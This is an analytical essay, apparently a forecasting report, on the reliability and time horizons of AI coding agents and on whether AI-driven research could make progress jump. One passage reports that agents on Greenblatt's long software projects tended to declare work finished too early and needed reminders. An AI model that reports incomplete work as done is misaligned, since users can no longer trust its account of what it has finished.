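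Another possible cause is that METR calculates both horizons from a single logistic curve, so the 80% figure depends on tasks of every length, including ones much longer than half an hour. A few surprising successes on long tasks flatten the curve and push the two horizons apart. The subject of the tasks can matter too. According to *How to game the METR plot*, an early version of the chart included only six tasks that took two to four hours, mostly from security contests. An agent that was bad at security would have looked bad at long tasks.

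A third explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) tested this with a Weibull curve, which medical researchers use for survival times. The chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the overall scale and κ determines how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard falls if κ is below 1, rises if κ is above 1, and stays constant if κ is 1, which gives the same curve as Ord's.

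Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for the human testers. People who get through the start of a task therefore seem to fail much less often later, while agents keep making errors. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value.

This convinced Ord to give up the assumption of a constant hazard rate, as he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. Opus 4.5 still puzzled him. A low κ would perfectly explain the wide gap between its two horizons, which on their own imply a κ of about 0.48, but Hamilton's estimate for the model was similar to those for other agents. Ord suspects that there is too little data on any one model.

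There is also too little data to choose between the curves. The Weibull curve was the better fit for seven of 14 language models, and METR's logistic curve for the other seven. The choice of curve hardly matters near 50% success but has a very large effect at 99%, as a calculation for Opus 4.5 shows. All four rows assume a 50% horizon of just under five hours.

| Assumption | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
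|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, the same for every task | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Constant hazard, two groups of tasks | 28 minutes | 1 minute |
| METR's logistic curve | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Weibull curve through the same two points | 27 minutes | 2 seconds |

The last three rows all fit everything METR reported, but they differ by a factor of 25. None of the 99% figures was measured. Hamilton thinks it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01%, and METR has a few hundred. A sudden improvement in very high reliability could therefore happen without showing up in the published horizons.

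### What repeated runs add

Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Hamilton's method can't show whether the hazard falls during a task. In the example of the two invented groups, the agent fails nearly all the long tasks in the hard group, so its successes on long tasks come from the easy group, where its hazard is low. The overall curve flattens as if the agent had become more careful, although its hazard stays the same within each task. Zhao proves that the curve can flatten like this even if the hazard rises within every task.

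Running the same task twice can help show whether the hazard is constant. If it is, two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task of the same kind, because either way the agent has to get through two hours of work without a fatal error. If the hazard fell during a task, the second hour would be safer than the first, so the single two-hour run would be more likely to succeed than the two separate runs, and if the hazard rose, it would be less likely.

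Zhao compared the two on METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling hazard in any model. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, the results suggested a rising hazard. The second release gave a similar result for most of the strongest models, but not when Zhao left out tasks whose human times METR had estimated rather than measured.

These results are tentative. The paper is a new preprint, and Zhao says AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code. The analysis also assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. If that is wrong, the apparent rise could mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Testing this assumption would require running agents on the same task cut off at several lengths, ideally with planted errors. A few researchers have begun experiments that vary a task's length or score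 every step, including one on long series of repetitive predictions, but such tasks are much simpler than building software.

The consistency of agents' results may matter more for a breakthrough. Zhao cites an analysis of the same data in which all of an agent's runs at a given task ended the same way in 83% of cases, whereas a model that assumed independent runs predicted about 60%. Many failures are therefore not random slips. Making agents more careful would remove the slips, but it would not help with tasks that an agent fails every time because it lacks a necessary skill.

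### Catching mistakes

We have assumed so far that a single wrong step ruins the whole task, but coding agents can often correct their own errors. If an agent makes errors at a rate of e per step and catches and repairs a share r of them, only a fraction e(1 − r) of its steps are fatal. With an error rate of 1%, the horizon grows with r as follows.

| Share of errors the agent repairs | Fatal errors per step | 50% horizon |
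|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 69 steps |
| 90% | 0.1% | 690 steps |
| 99% | 0.01% | 6,900 steps |

The agent makes as many errors in the last row as in the first, but it can work a hundred times as long. There is evidence that agents have become better at recovering from errors. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's staff read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model and 32 by a newer one. The newer model was much better at changing its approach after a mistake, while the GPT-4 model tended to repeat failed actions.

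Better recovery can make the horizon grow faster than exponentially. Suppose r rises by ten percentage points every four months, starting at 50%. The horizon goes from about 140 steps to 170, 230, 350 and then 690. The first increase is 25% and the last is 100%, and one more rise of ten points would remove the limit. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, argues that an agent that can notice and fix any mistake can keep going indefinitely, so at some point each doubling of the horizon must become easier than the one before.

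Whether a small fall produces a large jump depends on how hard the last errors are to catch. Hamilton points out that in many fields, going from 99.9% to 99.99% is a huge step. If the share of errors that an agent misses halves every four months, instead of falling by a fixed ten points, the horizon doubles every four months, so growth is only exponential. If the underlying error rate halves every four months too, the horizon doubles every two months, which is a steeper trend but still not a sudden jump.

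Repairs also have to be short. If an agent makes an error every 100 steps and each repair takes 50, the whole job takes twice as long, because some repair steps also go wrong and need repairs. If each repair takes 100 steps, the agent never finishes.

The agent may be unable to detect some of its errors by any means. If that share is 5%, r can't exceed 95%, and the horizon can't exceed about 1,400 steps until the underlying error rate falls. Greenblatt's argument holds only if the share is close to zero.

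A one-year step could come from better error repair alone. An agent that now repairs 90% of its errors would have to repair 98.75%, a rise of less than nine percentage points. One new technique for checking work might achieve that, whereas it is harder to imagine one technique that prevents seven out of eight errors of every kind. But the agent would still have to repair seven out of eight of the errors it now leaves in place, and those are presumably the hardest ones.

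### Months of work in one run

Greenblatt thinks recovery from errors has already transformed agents' work on software tasks that need few new ideas and whose results they can check easily. In March 2026 he estimated that the 50% horizon on these tasks was between a month and several years, if the agent had a good scaffold and could spend about as much as people would cost for the same work. This was about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, and possibly more than 100 times. He had expected it to be about four times.

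The agent first writes a large set of tests, then spends a very long time improving its program until they pass. A bad decision does little lasting harm because a failing test will usually expose it. Greenblatt also compared three kinds of tasks: those that agents can check themselves, those that only their developers can check, during training, and those that are hard for anyone to check. He thinks the gap between the first and second kinds is much larger than the gap between the second and third. If so, the long horizons come more from agents correcting themselves as they work than from the training that checkable tasks allow.

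Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth. One of the resulting programs came close to a commercial product or beat it in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was mostly worse than the best free alternative. The code was poor in both. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing instructions, much of which he could reuse, and had to remind the agents to keep going because they tended to declare the work finished too early. On a third project, which was to improve an AI method that experts had already refined, the agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mainly because they had few good ideas.

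He did not say what the projects were, so nobody else can check his estimates. The estimates also concern capability more than reliability. He expected the 50% horizon on these tasks to reach years or decades by the end of 2026, but the 90% horizon to reach only hours or days. With a constant hazard, a 50% horizon of one year would mean a 90% horizon of about eight weeks. His forecast therefore implies that agents will finish some very large projects while failing at some small ones, and a user who can't predict which will fail will still have to check everything.

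### Rebuilding whole programs

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, is a more public test. The agent has to rebuild one of 25 existing programs without seeing its source code. It can run the original any number of times, read the documentation and test its own version against sample cases. It succeeds only if its program produces exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides about a third of these tests, on average, so that the agent can't pass by memorising the answers.

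The best-known result concerns gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is about 40 cents to $3 for each hour the engineer would need. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, but they still failed the benchmark because it requires passing every test.

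When a program must pass every test to count as finished, a tiny improvement can look like a breakthrough. If a program had a 99.9% chance of passing each of 2,001 tests independently, it would pass all of them only 14% of the time. At 99.99%, that would rise to 82%. An agent could improve steadily on individual tests for years and then seem to master whole programs within a few months.

No such jump had appeared by June 2026. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%. Epoch AI thinks the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. All the models could rebuild small programs, but none could rebuild any of the largest. Failed attempts still typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

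A bigger budget doesn't seem to be enough to solve the large programs. *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026) reports that in April Epoch AI thought Opus 4.6 would plausibly rebuild its hardest example with more computation. That example was Pkl, Apple's language for writing configuration files, which has 61,000 lines of code according to Import AI (2026). In the June results, one run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, but the large programs were still unsolved. Epoch AI has since dropped the small programs from its leaderboard and raised the budget for most attempts, so later scores can't be compared with the 56%.

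The models' training data probably included the original code of many of these programs. Epoch AI tested for memorised code and found that agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed at others they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

### Errors that no test reveals

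In MirrorCode, the original program fully defines what the new one should do. Most software projects have no such reference, so an agent can pass all its own tests and still build the wrong thing. In a milder form of this problem, maintainers in METR's study rejected about half of the patches that had passed automated tests.

According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), people still have to step in because models have trouble working out what users want, respecting unwritten limits and foreseeing the long-term effects of a change. Experienced open-source maintainers wrote the benchmark's grading rules, and a solution that breaks an essential rule scores zero. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, compared with 54.6% and 53.3% on an earlier version with smaller tasks. Cognition designed the benchmark itself, but it also sells a coding agent, Devin, so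 it has little reason to exaggerate how often agents need help.

An agent that misreads a request will usually write tests that contain the same misreading. It rarely catches such errors itself, so its r for them is close to zero, and working longer only builds more on the mistake. Asking the user would catch some of these errors. Agents that knew better when to ask might therefore gain more horizon on ordinary work than they would from further improvements in testing.

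### When people stop checking

A smooth improvement can still change working life suddenly, because checking takes about as long for a good result as for a bad one. Suppose a task takes a programmer an hour, and checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. If the check reveals a failure, the programmer does the task by hand. If nobody checks, each failure adds ten hours of work later. The table shows the programmer's average time per task.

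| Agent's failure rate | If the programmer checks everything | If the programmer checks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 10% | 26 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 5% | 23 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 2.5% | 22 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 1.25% | 21 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 0.6% | 20 minutes | 4 minutes |

Once the agent's failure rate falls to about 3.7%, checking its work is no longer worthwhile. If the failure rate halves every four months, the programmer's best option goes from taking 32 minutes per task to 23 in the first eight months, then from 23 to 4 in the following year. Over that year, the programmer goes from handling two or three tasks an hour to about 15. The agent improves at the same rate throughout, so METR's chart would show nothing unusual.

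But users would have to know that the agent had passed the threshold. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 3.7% of the time, a programmer needs to see about 80 results in a row without a failure. A new release might behave differently, so the count would have to start again. Careful users will therefore stop checking later than they could have, and probably not all at once.

The threshold also depends on how much damage a failure can do. If an unnoticed failure causes a hundred hours of extra work instead of ten, as it might in a payment system, checking is worthwhile until the failure rate falls to about 0.3%. An agent on the same trend would reach this lower threshold 14 months later.

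Agents' failure rates also differ between codebases, and even within one. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* tested agents on 65 changes that the company's engineers had already made, nearly all of them to a codebase of 43 million lines. Agents passed 80% of trials on changes written only in Java, but 55% on changes that spanned Java and C++. If failures halved every four months, agents would take about five months to do as well on the mixed changes as they now do on the Java-only ones. A company with many kinds of code would cross a series of thresholds, and the whole industry would cross them over several years.

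This may explain why programmers disagree about which model was the breakthrough. One recalls that an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet felt like a big advance at his workplace because it was the first model that could reliably write routine code. Later models felt less important, since the routine code was already good enough and nobody there trusted any model with the core business logic.

Some users could avoid the wait by running an agent repeatedly until it succeeds. *Agent economics*, a forum post that builds on Ord's constant-hazard model, argues that this works only up to a sharp limit in task length. The agent's cost per success grows exponentially with the length of the task because it needs more attempts, while a person's cost grows only in proportion. If an agent has a one-hour half-life and each attempt costs a hundredth as much as a person, it is cheaper on tasks of up to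 about 6.6 hours. Making each attempt ten times cheaper raises the limit to about 10 hours, while doubling the half-life at the original price raises it to about 13.

The author concludes that lower prices won't help much and that a longer half-life requires agents that keep learning as they work, which some people expect to take another 5 to 20 years. The second claim looks too pessimistic, since the 50% horizon grew about eightfold between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The calculation is too optimistic about retries, because it assumes that each attempt is independent of the last and that recognising a success costs nothing. In METR's data, an agent that fails a task once will often fail it every time.

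## Could AI systems that do AI research bring about the jump?

AI systems that do AI research could make the trend much steeper, but they probably wouldn't bring about the jump in a single step. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, mostly because Anthropic uses AI in its own research. But if companies release a new model every three months, progress would have to be about five times as fast as it used to be for one release to be a full year ahead of the trend. Outsiders may still see a jump, because companies use their best models for months before releasing them.

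### How AI speeds up AI research

To test an idea for a better training method, a researcher writes the code, starts a training run on a small model, waits for it to finish, interprets the result and chooses what to try next. Coding agents mainly speed up writing the code. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that people at Anthropic used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's researchers can test experimental tools in a day instead of several.

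More experiments should lead to better training methods, and so to a stronger model sooner. The company gives that model to its researchers, who use it to test their next ideas even faster, and the cycle repeats. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which many years of progress happen in months once agents automate AI research.

Faster coding alone can't bring about the jump. Suppose an experiment takes two days to write, three to run and one to interpret. An agent that wrote the code instantly would shorten the cycle from six days to four, making the researcher 1.5 times as fast. Researchers can run several experiments at once, but then they need more chips, which other teams also want. Some experiments are also slow because the effect being studied appears only in a large model after weeks of training.

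Someone also has to decide which experiments are worth running. TechRadar lists research judgement and experiment planning among the things OpenAI's agents still do badly. If agents test ten times as many ideas but the extra ideas are mostly poor, the company gets much less than ten times the progress.

### When the loop fades and when it grows

Each improvement in AI also tends to take more research than the last, because researchers find the easy ideas first. The loop grows only if better models speed up research by more than the problems get harder; otherwise it fades.

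The best models gain about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Suppose each further 14-point gain takes 50% more research than the one before, while the company's staff and computing power stay the same. The table shows how many months each gain would take.

| How much each gain speeds up research | First gain | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (the loop fades) | 12 | 14 | 17 | 21 |
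| 50% (the loop holds) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 100% (the loop grows) | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

In the last row, each gain takes three quarters as long as the one before, so an infinite series of gains would fit into four years. In practice, a shortage of chips or the length of training runs would slow the loop well before then. Until that happened, the pace would rise from 14 points a year to about 33 by the fourth gain, without a sudden jump.

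AI companies also keep adding staff and chips, which can hide a weak loop. If the company in the first row increased both by a fifth with every gain, its progress would look as steady as the progress in the second row. A loop is self-sustaining only if progress would keep its pace without added staff and chips. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a formal model of this question in METR's *Notes* in July 2026. In a paper that September, Cunningham and his coauthors judged that the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

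That judgement is compatible with a large speed-up. If AI doubled researchers' productivity but then raised it no further, progress would speed up for a while and then slow down as the problems got harder. The trend would stay steeper only if AI's help kept growing. METR considered a marked acceleration at Anthropic surprising for a similar reason, since diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power would normally slow it.

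### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had a team at Anthropic equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records, including staff surveys, headcount, training computation, spending on agents, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

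The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that different assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. At the lower end, there would be almost no acceleration to explain. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this could be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

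Based on this measurement, the interviews and other records, most of METR's team thinks that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team disagreed internally, and METR says it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR looked for obstacles that might stop progress in the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data, chips for experiments or better training methods, and saw no evidence of a serious one. This finding matters more for the future of the loop than the doubling does. But METR changed its mind about the obstacles several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view.

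Readers can't check the assessment themselves. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, including the analysis of possible obstacles. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full report might not settle the matter.

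Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable reason to withhold them, but it means the public has to take METR's word for the most important part of the case.

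### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If the old rate was 14 points a year and the new one is 28, AI would account for about 11 of the extra 14 points, and Anthropic's rate would have risen to about 17 points a year without it. METR calls the 80% estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

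METR is confident that a faster increase in training computation did not cause the acceleration. But it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and one person it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI's share would then have grown during 2026, as we would expect if better AI systems were speeding up AI research.

Staff surveys give much higher figures for how much AI helps people. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The employees voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

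Even an accurate figure of 12 would not mean that models improve 12 times as fast, because research needs computing power as well as people. If progress depended equally on both and computing power stayed the same, the pace of progress would grow with the square root of researchers' productivity. A factor of 12 would then make progress about 3.5 times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range.

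People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned an earlier Anthropic survey in which staff reported being four times as productive with AI. It guessed that AI sped up staff by a factor of about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. By the square-root rule, a speedup of 1.55 would make progress only about 25% faster. In May, METR (2026) criticised another Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and leading framing, and because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

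The amount of code Anthropic produces is a more objective measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, and every project needs fixed amounts of both, even instant coding could only double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. An eightfold increase means something else changed too. Researchers may have found ways to replace other work with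 code, which would be a real gain, or they may be writing code that is worth less.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. One reader raised a less impressive possibility in a reply to Kwa, saying that his own team can now test more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before.

### What the companies measure

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to decide how much of it Claude had led.

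If the 26% refers to working time, it can't explain a doubled pace by itself. Even if Claude did its share instantly, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, so research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Most of the gain would have to come from AI helping with work that people lead, which is what Anthropic's staff told METR. They also described early signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

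OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI's supporting data suggest that a system can meet this definition and still be too unreliable to work for a day without close supervision. Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. In October, agents finished about a third of tasks of that length without help.

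OpenAI's November update divides the evidence into three kinds: what goes into research (such as agents and computing power), how researchers work, and how much the models improve. Most of the dramatic figures concern the first two and show that researchers use agents heavily and run more experiments. But as TechRadar points out, more activity does not establish that science is moving faster. OpenAI's version of the ECI is rising only slightly faster than Epoch AI's estimate for the best models, far from a doubled pace.

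### Self-improvement in 2027?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the loop could lead to full recursive self-improvement in 2027, with AI systems developing their successors without people. He points out that METR's doubling agrees with what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about themselves, and that METR found no clear obstacle to further acceleration. He says a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He also cites Benjamin Todd, who projected from Anthropic's measurements of Claude's share of its research that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

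Recent forecasts of acceleration have been too low. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The estimate published with Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, was at least 1.5 times.

Sceptics doubt that the loop explains much of the speed-up. Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. As an invented example, if Anthropic's models had been improving by 10 points a year while the best models overall improved by 14, a 1.9-fold acceleration would take Anthropic to 19 points a year, only about 1.4 times the industry's rate. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears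 to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't settle how much AI contributed.

The forecasts for 2027 also rest on very little data. Todd's extrapolation starts from a share that was close to zero in February, and a curve fitted to so few months of data could as easily level off at 50% as reach 100%. The tasks that remain are probably the hardest to automate. In February 2026, before most of this evidence existed, Kwa used a simple model to predict that AI would not do 99% of AI research and development until about 2032.

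METR's doubling is also strongest as evidence about the tasks that agents already do best. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it may apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. On real research work at OpenAI, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time has barely grown. If the same is true at Anthropic, the loop is improving benchmark scores much faster than reliability. But METR also saw signs that the AECI has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

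The evidence for some acceleration at Anthropic is good, because METR had wide access and no obvious reason to exaggerate. There is much weaker evidence that the whole industry has doubled its pace or that AI will run the research by 2027.

### What a doubled pace would look like

If progress in the industry's best models sped up as much as METR thinks Anthropic's has, they would gain 28 points a year instead of 14. By Naam's rule of five points per doubling, the 80% time horizon would then double about every two months instead of every four.

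A company that releases a model every three months would gain about 7 points with each release, compared with 3.5 before. Each release would therefore add three months to the company's lead over the old trend, and the fourth would be a year ahead. At three times the old rate, the top of METR's range, each release would add six months. A single release would add a year only if progress ran at five times the old rate, or 70 points a year.

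The loop could reach that speed if AI took over nearly all the work that people still do. As in Brooks's formula, AI that did half the work instantly would only double the pace of research, but AI that did 99% of it instantly would make research a hundred times as fast. The largest gains therefore come at the end, when agents become reliable enough that researchers can stop checking them. If a company's agents became that reliable within a few months, its research might accelerate very sharply.

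Waiting for experiments would limit how much AI agents could speed up research. If experiments take up a quarter of the research cycle and nobody can shorten them, research can be at most four times as fast, however good the agents are. Current agents also fail at most of their attempts to launch training runs at OpenAI, and a failed run can waste computing power as well as time.

### Models that the public can't see

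A company can have several generations of models that its competitors and customers know nothing about. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. Its staff can use a new model to develop the next one long before customers see either.

Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it, to place released and unreleased models on the same timeline. The newest unreleased models were evidence against a single jump.

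Delays in releasing models can distort the public record even if nothing sudden happens inside the company. Suppose a company normally waits six months before releasing a model, but then releases its newest model immediately because of pressure from a competitor. The table shows what outsiders would see if the previous release was three months earlier and they expected a gain of 3.5 points over those three months.

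| Inside the company | Public gain | Lead over the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace, usual delay | 3.5 points | none |
| Doubled pace, usual delay | 7 points | 3 months |
| Old pace, delay ends | 10.5 points | 6 months |
| Doubled pace, delay ends | 21 points | 15 months |

The last row would count as a trend break for anyone who relied on public models, although the company's employees would have seen steady progress. A long gap between releases can have the same effect. If a company doubled its pace and released nothing for a year, its next model would gain 28 points and be a year ahead of the old trend.

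A growing delay between building models and releasing them can hide faster progress inside a company. Suppose a company's internal pace doubled from 14 points a year to 28, but its release delay grew by six months over that year. Its public models would still gain only 14 points. A steady public trend is therefore weak evidence that progress inside the companies is steady, especially if they hold models back for safety reasons.

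Outside testers usually have little time to discover such a gap. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. The investigation at Anthropic went much deeper, but its results also came late. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the same report and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

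In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. At a doubled pace, Anthropic's models would have gained another 8 or 9 points in the sixteen weeks between that date and the review, about seven months of progress at the old rate.

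## Which new training methods were expected to bring a jump, and what came of them?

Only one of the three training methods that people expected to bring a jump came close to doing so. In 2024, reasoning trained by reinforcement learning put the best models well ahead of their old trend within six months. However, OpenAI had apparently had an early version for about a year, and it delivered the gain over several releases. In 2025, OpenAI used a second method, which scores answers that are hard to check, to earn a gold-medal score in mathematics, but no visible jump in coding followed. The third method, learning during use, might help most with ordinary software work, but it has the least evidence behind it.

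### Reasoning before answering

A reasoning model writes out its steps before it answers, and RL trains it to make those steps useful. OpenAI has published few details of its procedure, but in the basic method a program scores only the final answer, so nobody has to grade the steps.

According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its o1 model learned in this way to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when it was stuck. Coding agents need the same skills to recover from errors, so it was reasonable to expect them to benefit. The training also lets a model make use of much longer reasoning. In one comparison, the useful length grew about thirtyfold, and the extra length improved results far more than the training did at a fixed length.

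The public first heard of this work as a rumour in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had fired and reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that staff had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. Some at the company thought a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") might be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks.

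Given vast computing resources, Q* could reportedly solve math problems only at the level of grade-school students, but this made researchers very optimistic about its future. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the claims about Q*. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* notes that a source told the technology site The Verge that the board never received such a letter.

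Q* is generally thought to be an early form of the project that OpenAI later called Strawberry. OpenAI released Strawberry as o1-preview in September 2024, ten months after the first reports of Q*. Metz (2024) reported that it was meant for multi-step problems, including complicated coding questions, but could not yet browse the web or accept uploaded files. The full o1 followed in December. OpenAI announced o3 about two weeks later and released it in April 2025, seventeen months after the first reports of Q*.

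The table shows the effect on three measures. The ECI scores are from Epoch AI, with 90% intervals in brackets. Codeforces hosts programming contests and rates contestants with a system much like the one used in chess. OpenAI rated the models by simulating these contests.

| Model | Released | ECI | Codeforces rating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 (124–131) | 808 | – |
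| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 (reference) | – | – |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 (132–139) | 1,258 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 (141–144) | 1,673 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 (145–149) | – | about 1.5 hours |

On Codeforces, GPT-4o did better than 11% of human contestants, o1-preview better than 62% and o1 better than 89%. But contest problems are short puzzles with complete instructions, and the models had ten submissions for each. The ratings are weak evidence of whether a model can navigate a large codebase or succeed every time.

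### How large was the step?

The rise on the ECI from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 put the best models about a year ahead of the old trend of 8 points a year. Epoch AI finds that the best models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. Compared with that slower trend, the two OpenAI releases together were about nineteen months ahead.

Neither release alone gained a full year on the trend. At 6 points a year, o1-preview gained about nine months and o1 gained almost eleven more. If OpenAI had released only o1, the same progress would have counted as a trend break of more than a year and a half. The split between the two is uncertain because o1-preview's interval is wide, and if its true score was near 132, o1 broke the trend by itself.

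OpenAI published test results for o1 on the day it released o1-preview, so people inside the company saw the two steps closer together than the public did. Hunter Lightman, one of the researchers, told the investment firm Sequoia Capital about an "aha moment" when the method began to work and the model's outputs started to show a different approach to problems. Until then, he had been less convinced than his colleague Noam Brown. His account supports the idea of a sudden discovery, but it describes when researchers became confident, which can be long before a product is good.

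o1-preview looks less exceptional beside the other releases of that autumn. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI classes as a model without reasoning, scored 134.3 in October, only 1.5 points below o1-preview. By February 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had also matched o1-preview without reasoning. o1 stands out more. OpenAI's own GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning released almost three months after o1, still scored five points lower.

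Competitors quickly copied the method. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that beat o1-preview by four points, and Google took the lead from o1 at the end of March. Epoch AI calculates that o1 had led for a little over three months, the second-longest lead on record after GPT-4's lead of roughly a year. Customers who waited about three months could therefore buy similar capability from several companies.

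After o1, progress was fast but regular. o3 came out four months later and scored 4.4 points more, almost exactly in line with the new rate of 14 points a year. OpenAI also found that o1's accuracy rose smoothly as it used more computation in training or on each answer. However, its charts plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computation again. A company can do that only in stages, as it gets more chips, which helps explain why the discovery led to a steeper trend after the initial step.

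I would call this a step of around a year, in two instalments, followed by a steeper trend.

For coding agents, most of the benefit came in the second part. Developers had to combine reasoning with tools before an agent could use it on a real project. The Princeton study found that reasoning models improved less in reliability than in accuracy.

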